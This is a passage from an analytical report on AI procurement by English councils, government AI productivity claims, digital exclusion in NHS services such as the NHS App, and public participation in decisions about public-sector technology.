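| Create governance structures, contract templates and assessment frameworks | The LGA's standard assessment templates, and GDS Local's work on lock-in |
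| Recommend skills and training for buyers | Self-assessment and examples from other councils in the playbook, as described by MHCLG Digital |

The lack of evidence is the most serious gap, because good guidance, contracts and training all depend on knowing what has worked. GDS Local may not fill it, because its remit is technology in general and its role is to "catalyse, enable and champion" (GDS, 2026), which doesn't sound like a power to make councils publish their results.

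### The government's drive to adopt AI

While councils wait for that evidence, central government is spending on the assumption that AI will pay off. The 2025 Spending Review promised a "step change" in investment in digital technology and AI. In a written answer in May 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026), the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra put the potential gains at up to £45 billion a year. Up to £36 billion of that would come from simplifying and automating delivery. She was answering a question about AI, but the estimate comes from a review of digital government, and services can be simplified without AI.

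The Public Accounts Committee wanted the government to take up AI, but in March 2025 it doubted that the foundations were in place. The government had prioritised 72 old IT systems as its highest risks, but 21 of them still had no funding for repairs. Around half the roles advertised in civil service digital and data campaigns in 2024 went unfilled. DSIT had no systematic way to collect and share what departments learned from pilots, and the committee told it to set one up.

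Fifteen months later, the government's account was fairly similar. GDS's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) describes successful pilots that were slow to scale, teams that struggled to show value early on, and departments that repeated each other's work. Its examples of success include probation tools that have summarised more than 150,000 meetings. That number measures use, and would be the same if probation officers had rewritten every summary. GDS also credits AI with helping to shorten turnaround times for NHS scans, which patients would notice, but gives no figure. It now plans fewer, larger projects, which should reduce duplication, but a mistake in any one of them will do more harm.

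In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute published a briefing on productivity claims, also called *Measuring up*. Sumedha Deshmukh and Matt Davies wrote it, not Studman. Parker explains that some of the research they examined asks staff to estimate how much time AI saved them, without letting them answer that a task took longer. Other studies break jobs into tasks and ask an AI system which of them AI could do. Researchers rarely count the lifetime cost of the technology or return after a pilot to see whether the savings lasted. Deshmukh calls the evidence "much more mixed" than the headline figures suggest (quoted in Markson, 2026, *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*).

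Deshmukh and Davies recommend that researchers report ranges and check people's estimates against observed work. Parker adds that the briefing isn't meant to single out particular studies. That is understandable, but it makes it hard to tell how much these faults affect any one estimate, including the £45 billion figure.

GDS argues for moving faster because government finds out what AI is good for by testing it in live services and then expanding what works. Delay also hurts people using slow services. ai@cam's *AI can unlock productivity in public services* mentions poor communication among medical staff and the frustration of dealing with a local council, though it warns that hype is hard to tell from realistic opportunities. The technology is also improving quickly, so a council would learn little from a two-year trial of a 2024 model about what it could buy today.

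The institute's director, Gaia Marcus, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Digital centre of Government* (2025) inquiry that people hold public bodies to a higher standard because they can't opt out. Someone who dislikes how Tesco handles their data can shop elsewhere, but they can't choose another social services department. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government told the same inquiry that government often doesn't fully understand what it is buying, or how one purchase will constrain later ones.

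A council can often have both speed and evidence. Staggering the start dates at Eastmere would delay half the teams by three months, but it would give the council a comparison group for very little money. Speed and evidence conflict more where a system could do lasting harm before anyone has measured it. Open Rights Group's *AI and the Public Sector* (2026) has a helpful matrix for this, which sorts public service tasks by how much they vary and by whether errors would interfere with people's rights, taking into account whether the damage is reversible.

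On that basis, a council could quickly adopt a tool that summarises internal meetings, but insist on a proper trial for one that helps decide whether a child stays with their family. Eastmere's note-drafting software is harder to classify, because a social worker can easily restore a missing sentence but may not notice that it is missing.

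## Digital health services, inequality and public participation

A resident might spot what is missing from a case note about them, if the council let them read it. Before her procurement research, Studman studied digital health services, starting with the people who use them. The Ada Lovelace Institute published *Access denied?* in September 2023 with the Health Foundation, a UK health and care charity. *Access denied?* covers services that patients use themselves, such as apps for booking a GP (a family doctor), online symptom forms, video appointments and online medical records.

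### Who did the interviewing

Studman led the writing, and six people with experience of poverty did the interviews. All six belonged to the APLE Collective, a national anti-poverty group in which 17 members had initially shown interest. The institute paid the six interviewers as "peer researchers". In workshops from March 2022, they learned how to interview and helped write the questions.

Between August and October 2022 the peer researchers conducted 25 interviews with 26 people, aged 25 to 77, in England and Scotland. They recruited their own friends, relatives, neighbours and colleagues. The questions covered the local area, getting care, medical records and the pandemic. Some were open, but one asked about times when people had waited for care and thought they should have had priority, which was likely to bring out complaints. Two institute researchers analysed the transcripts and asked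 the peer researchers to comment on the themes.

People may tell a friend things about addiction or money that they wouldn't tell a stranger. But friends often have similar lives, and the sample had little ethnic diversity, which Studman and her colleagues call a serious limitation. Migrants and asylum seekers joined some early workshops but couldn't continue. The study also had no comparison group of better-off patients, so it can't show how many of these frustrations are specific to people in poverty.

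### How a working service can widen a gap

Some interviewees liked digital services. One who worked full time could take 20 minutes out for a call instead of travelling to the surgery. But another, who was trying to see a doctor, had twice filled in an online form that ended by telling them to see one. Some couldn't afford mobile data every month. One said they tended "not to bother" if they couldn't phone and speak to a person.

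All of this can happen even when the software works properly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people want one of a surgery's 100 appointments. If they all phone, each has a 50% chance. The surgery then releases 80 appointments on an app at 7am and keeps 20 for callers at 8am. If 150 patients can use the app, 53% of them get an appointment, but only 40% of the other 50 do, so the people without the app are worse off than before. If they are also sicker on average, the health gap grows. Keeping 25 appointments for callers would make the chances equal again.

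Interviewees also resented having to repeat their history to each new professional, which is particularly hard on people with several conditions or a traumatic past. Yet some feared that officials deciding on their benefits could see their health data. Joining up records would reduce this repetition but could increase that fear. Studman and her colleagues leave this tension for further research, though letting clinicians share records while barring other uses would address much of both concerns.

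An accurate health record can still mislead if it is incomplete. One interviewee's record showed that they were overweight and almost diabetic. Because they had never used addiction services, it didn't show that they had gained the weight while concentrating on staying clean. They described being reminded about their weight without being offered support. A risk model using the same record could correctly identify them as high-risk and still prompt the wrong kind of help.

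Interviewees' distrust often came from their view of the National Health Service (NHS) rather than from any particular app. They thought it was underfunded and suspected that new technology was a way to cut costs. Some thought that private companies were after NHS money or patient data. Not all of these fears were well founded, and one interviewee admitted not knowing which stories were true. But distrust has effects whether or not it is justified. Millions of people opted out of a national scheme to share GP data for planning and research, and the government put it on hold. If poorer patients are more likely to opt out, planners will know less about the people whose needs are greatest.

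Access also depended on location. One person couldn't join a trial of a sleep app because of their postcode, and another's surgery hadn't turned on appointment booking. GP practices in deprived areas tend to have less money and fewer staff relative to their patients' needs, so they may also have the least time to help patients get online.

### Exclusion and bias need different remedies

Digital exclusion means being unable to use online services for lack of a device, a connection, skills, money or confidence. Bias in data or a model can also affect people who have no trouble getting online. A patient with a new phone and a good connection can still get a bad result from a system trained mostly on data from other kinds of people.

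Digital exclusion and bias in tools such as risk scores need different remedies, and fixing one doesn't fix the other. People excluded from digital services need devices, cheaper data, training and a staffed phone line. One interviewee's local housing department gave some families iPads and a year's free internet, which is a good remedy but a temporary one. To address bias, the developer has to test error rates for different groups and fix the data or the model, or the buyer has to stop using it.

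One can also lead to the other. If a model predicts which patients will miss appointments, someone who missed two because they had no phone credit to rearrange them will look unreliable. A surgery might then offer them fewer convenient slots.

In a survey the Ada Lovelace Institute published in 2021, 19% of respondents had no smartphone, 14% had no internet access and 8% had neither, so a quarter lacked at least one. *Did COVID-19 reduce the digital divide?* (Connolly, Costa-Font and Srivastava, 2025), a review of UK research, gives figures for 2023.

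| Year | Group | Share without access or use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | All survey respondents | 19% no smartphone, 14% no internet, 8% neither |
| 2023 | People over 65 | 31% did not use the internet at home |
| 2023 | People aged 35 to 44 | 4% did not use the internet at home |
| 2023 | Households in the lowest socioeconomic group | 21% did not use the internet at home |
| 2023 | Households in the highest socioeconomic group | 6% did not use the internet at home |

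The two sets of figures measure different things, so they don't show a trend. They also miss people who are online only when they can afford it. Citizens Advice research cited in *Access denied?* found that a million people cancelled their broadband in the year to May 2023 because of its cost. People on Universal Credit were more than six times as likely to have done so as everyone else.

### The NHS App

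The best test of the study's findings is the NHS App, which patients in England use to book appointments, order prescriptions and read their records. *Evaluating the national rollout of the NHS App in England* (Greaves, Papoutsi and colleagues, 2026) combined interviews and focus groups with usage data for GP practices. Up to May 2021, registrations were 25% lower in the most deprived practices. They were 36% higher in practices with the highest proportion of White patients, a difference that the sample for *Access denied?* was poorly suited to detecting. Some features also worked only in certain areas, as Studman's interviewees had found.

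These figures are averages for whole practices, so they can't show which patients registered. They are also old, and by late 2024 the gap in logins between deprived and better-off areas had narrowed but not closed.

Greaves and colleagues also found that appointment bookings through the app were about 58% higher in the practices that patients found easiest to reach by phone. If patients used the app mainly to get around a jammed phone line, bookings should have been lower in those practices. Perhaps well-run practices manage both the phone and the app well, in which case patients of a struggling practice could lose out on both.

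It is less clear how much people miss by not having the app. In December 2025 Ipsos polled patients and carers for the King's Fund, a health think tank, and 66% had experienced at least one administrative problem in the past year. App users and non-users had similar views of how well the NHS communicates, according to Digital Health News' *NHS App ‘not improving patients’ views on NHS admin’* (2026). In 2024 users had been more positive. Users may have more appointments that can go wrong, so the poll doesn't prove that the app is useless. But it is a reason not to assume that groups who use the app less always get worse care.

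An Oxford study of urgent eye care, one of those that Connolly and her co-authors reviewed, found that patients in the poorest areas were less likely to use virtual appointments. But 27% of patients managed virtually did not have their problem resolved, compared with about 6% of those seen in person. The two groups may have had different problems, but on those figures, patients in the poorest areas may not have lost much by using the virtual service less.

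### Does digital care free staff for everyone else?

Supporters of digital services argue that patients who are happy online will free up phone lines and waiting rooms for those who aren't. As with Eastmere's note-drafting software, any time saved helps only if it goes to the people who need it. In the invented surgery above, the app might save the receptionists hours of phone calls without creating any extra GP appointments.

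Some evidence supports the argument. Connolly and colleagues found cases where digital care helped services to prioritise patients. In a study of primary care for older adults during the pandemic, appointments fell overall, but people in the most deprived areas had a relative increase in face-to-face and telephone consultations compared with those in the least deprived. This is consistent with the argument, but the pandemic changed so much at once that digital services may not have caused it. However, of the five studies in the review that dealt with poorer patients, three found that those patients lost out. Five studies are few, but the finding fits what Studman's interviewees described.

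*Access denied?* accepts part of the argument and recommends automating simple administrative work so that clinicians have more time with patients. Tools for staff have an advantage because the patient doesn't need to own or learn anything. Digital Health News reports that NHS England is giving Microsoft's Copilot to 505,000 staff. If the tool saves time, a patient with no smartphone could benefit as much as anyone.

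As health secretary, Wes Streeting said AI tools in the NHS App would "democratise healthcare" by giving NHS patients the convenience that private patients have. Catia Nicodemo, a health economist at Brunel, warned in response that a digital-first approach could exclude older adults, according to Digital Health News' *NHS digital plans risk worsening health inequalities, say academics*. The tools may help most patients and still leave some further behind.

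The law only partly protects those patients. Good Things Foundation's *Mitigating risks of digital exclusion in health systems* points out that the Public Sector Equality Duty doesn't explicitly require public bodies to consider digital access. Integrated care boards, which plan local NHS services, do have a duty to reduce inequalities in access. NHS Providers' *Assessing digital inclusion in the NHS* (2026) offers them an index of where digital barriers are greatest. This should help them decide where to send support, although an index of places can't identify individuals, such as someone in a prosperous town who has just cancelled their broadband.

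### Choices that an audit can't settle

Public participation means involving members of the public in decisions about whether and how a public body uses a technology. The main argument for it is that some of these decisions are political. One example is whether to adopt the fraud-detection system that Jones imagines, which would lead to fewer false accusations but change who is wrongly accused.

An audit can't settle this. In an invented example, the old system wrongly flags 1,000 people a year, 100 of them disabled, and the new one wrongly flags 600, 300 of them disabled. An auditor can confirm these numbers, but not whether wrongly flagging 400 fewer people overall justifies wrongly flagging 200 more disabled people. That depends on what people owe each other and on what happens to someone after a flag, which could be a phone call to check a payslip or the loss of a month's rent.

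Equality law may rule out the new system, so some decisions are not open to a vote. This limit is useful because a public panel might accept a system that puts the burden on other people. A randomly chosen panel might also include nobody who claims the benefit. Participation works best within legal limits, with some places on the panel reserved for the people most affected.

Voters elect councillors to make such choices, but few people choose a councillor for their views on false positives, and officials may settle the question in a specification that no councillor reads. Opinion surveys cost less than panels and give officials some information about public attitudes. The Ada Lovelace Institute's review of existing research found that people were positive about some uses of AI in health but worried about its use in decisions such as eligibility for benefits. But people answering a general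 question about AI don't have to choose between the two fraud systems.

Jones suggests citizens' assemblies and participatory impact assessments, but admits it is unclear how public bodies should put participation into practice. Foundation models make participation harder still. People can judge a fraud system because they know what it is for, but a general model could end up being used to draft letters or sort casework.

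### What official guidance asks for

The documents that Studman and her colleagues reviewed for *Buying AI* give councils little help with public engagement. Only some mention it, and many of those treat it as something to do after a service has started or gone wrong. By then the council has signed the contract, so residents can ask for changes but can't easily reject the service.

The appendix to *Buying AI* includes one better passage, in which the data protection regulator recommends "participatory design" through citizens' juries, focus groups or other methods. The regulator explains that people with direct experience can point out biases hidden in a dataset. In a note on social value, by contrast, the Cabinet Office expects consultations to be "digital by default". It also tells authorities to think about people unfamiliar with modern IT, but a council that followed the default could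 consult about digital exclusion without hearing from anyone affected by it.

Studman and her colleagues want guidance to specify when engagement should be a priority, but they don't provide a test for this. A reasonable test would be whether the AI system could affect someone's income, care or liberty, even indirectly.

### Cost, delay and tokenism

The University of Bath's *Participatory research benchmarking report* (2022) advises managers to accept that good participatory research takes a lot of time and resources. *Access denied?*, the main participatory study that lists Studman as an author, took 18 months from the first workshop to publication, and no council could spend that long on every purchase.

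Most purchases don't need a public panel, and several councils buying similar care software could share one. The GP data scheme shows that leaving the public out can also cause delay, although better consultation might not have saved the scheme.

Tokenism is a more serious worry, because a panel that changes nothing wastes people's time and makes a decision look more legitimate than it is. *Buying AI* warns that stretched councils may turn public benefit into a "check-box" exercise, and participation could easily become one too. Beckett (2025), in *Getting the best from a public advisory panel*, reports that two panels led to "tangible improvements" in the research programmes they advised, one of which was about public voices in AI. Beckett convened both panels, so this isn't independent evidence, but she also says they were difficult to run. Participation was limited even in *Access denied?*,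 where peer researchers shaped the questions and commented on the findings, which the NHS had no obligation to act on.

The best protection against tokenism is to let people make a specific decision while it is still open. Before Eastmere signs its contract for note-drafting software, it could invite a dozen residents and family carers to two sessions, paying for their time and travel and requiring no online form. They would compare sample notes with the conversations they came from and decide which omissions are serious. The council would use their list in the contract to define which errors count towards the maximum error rate, and would publish its reasons for leaving anything out. This might delay the purchase by a month.
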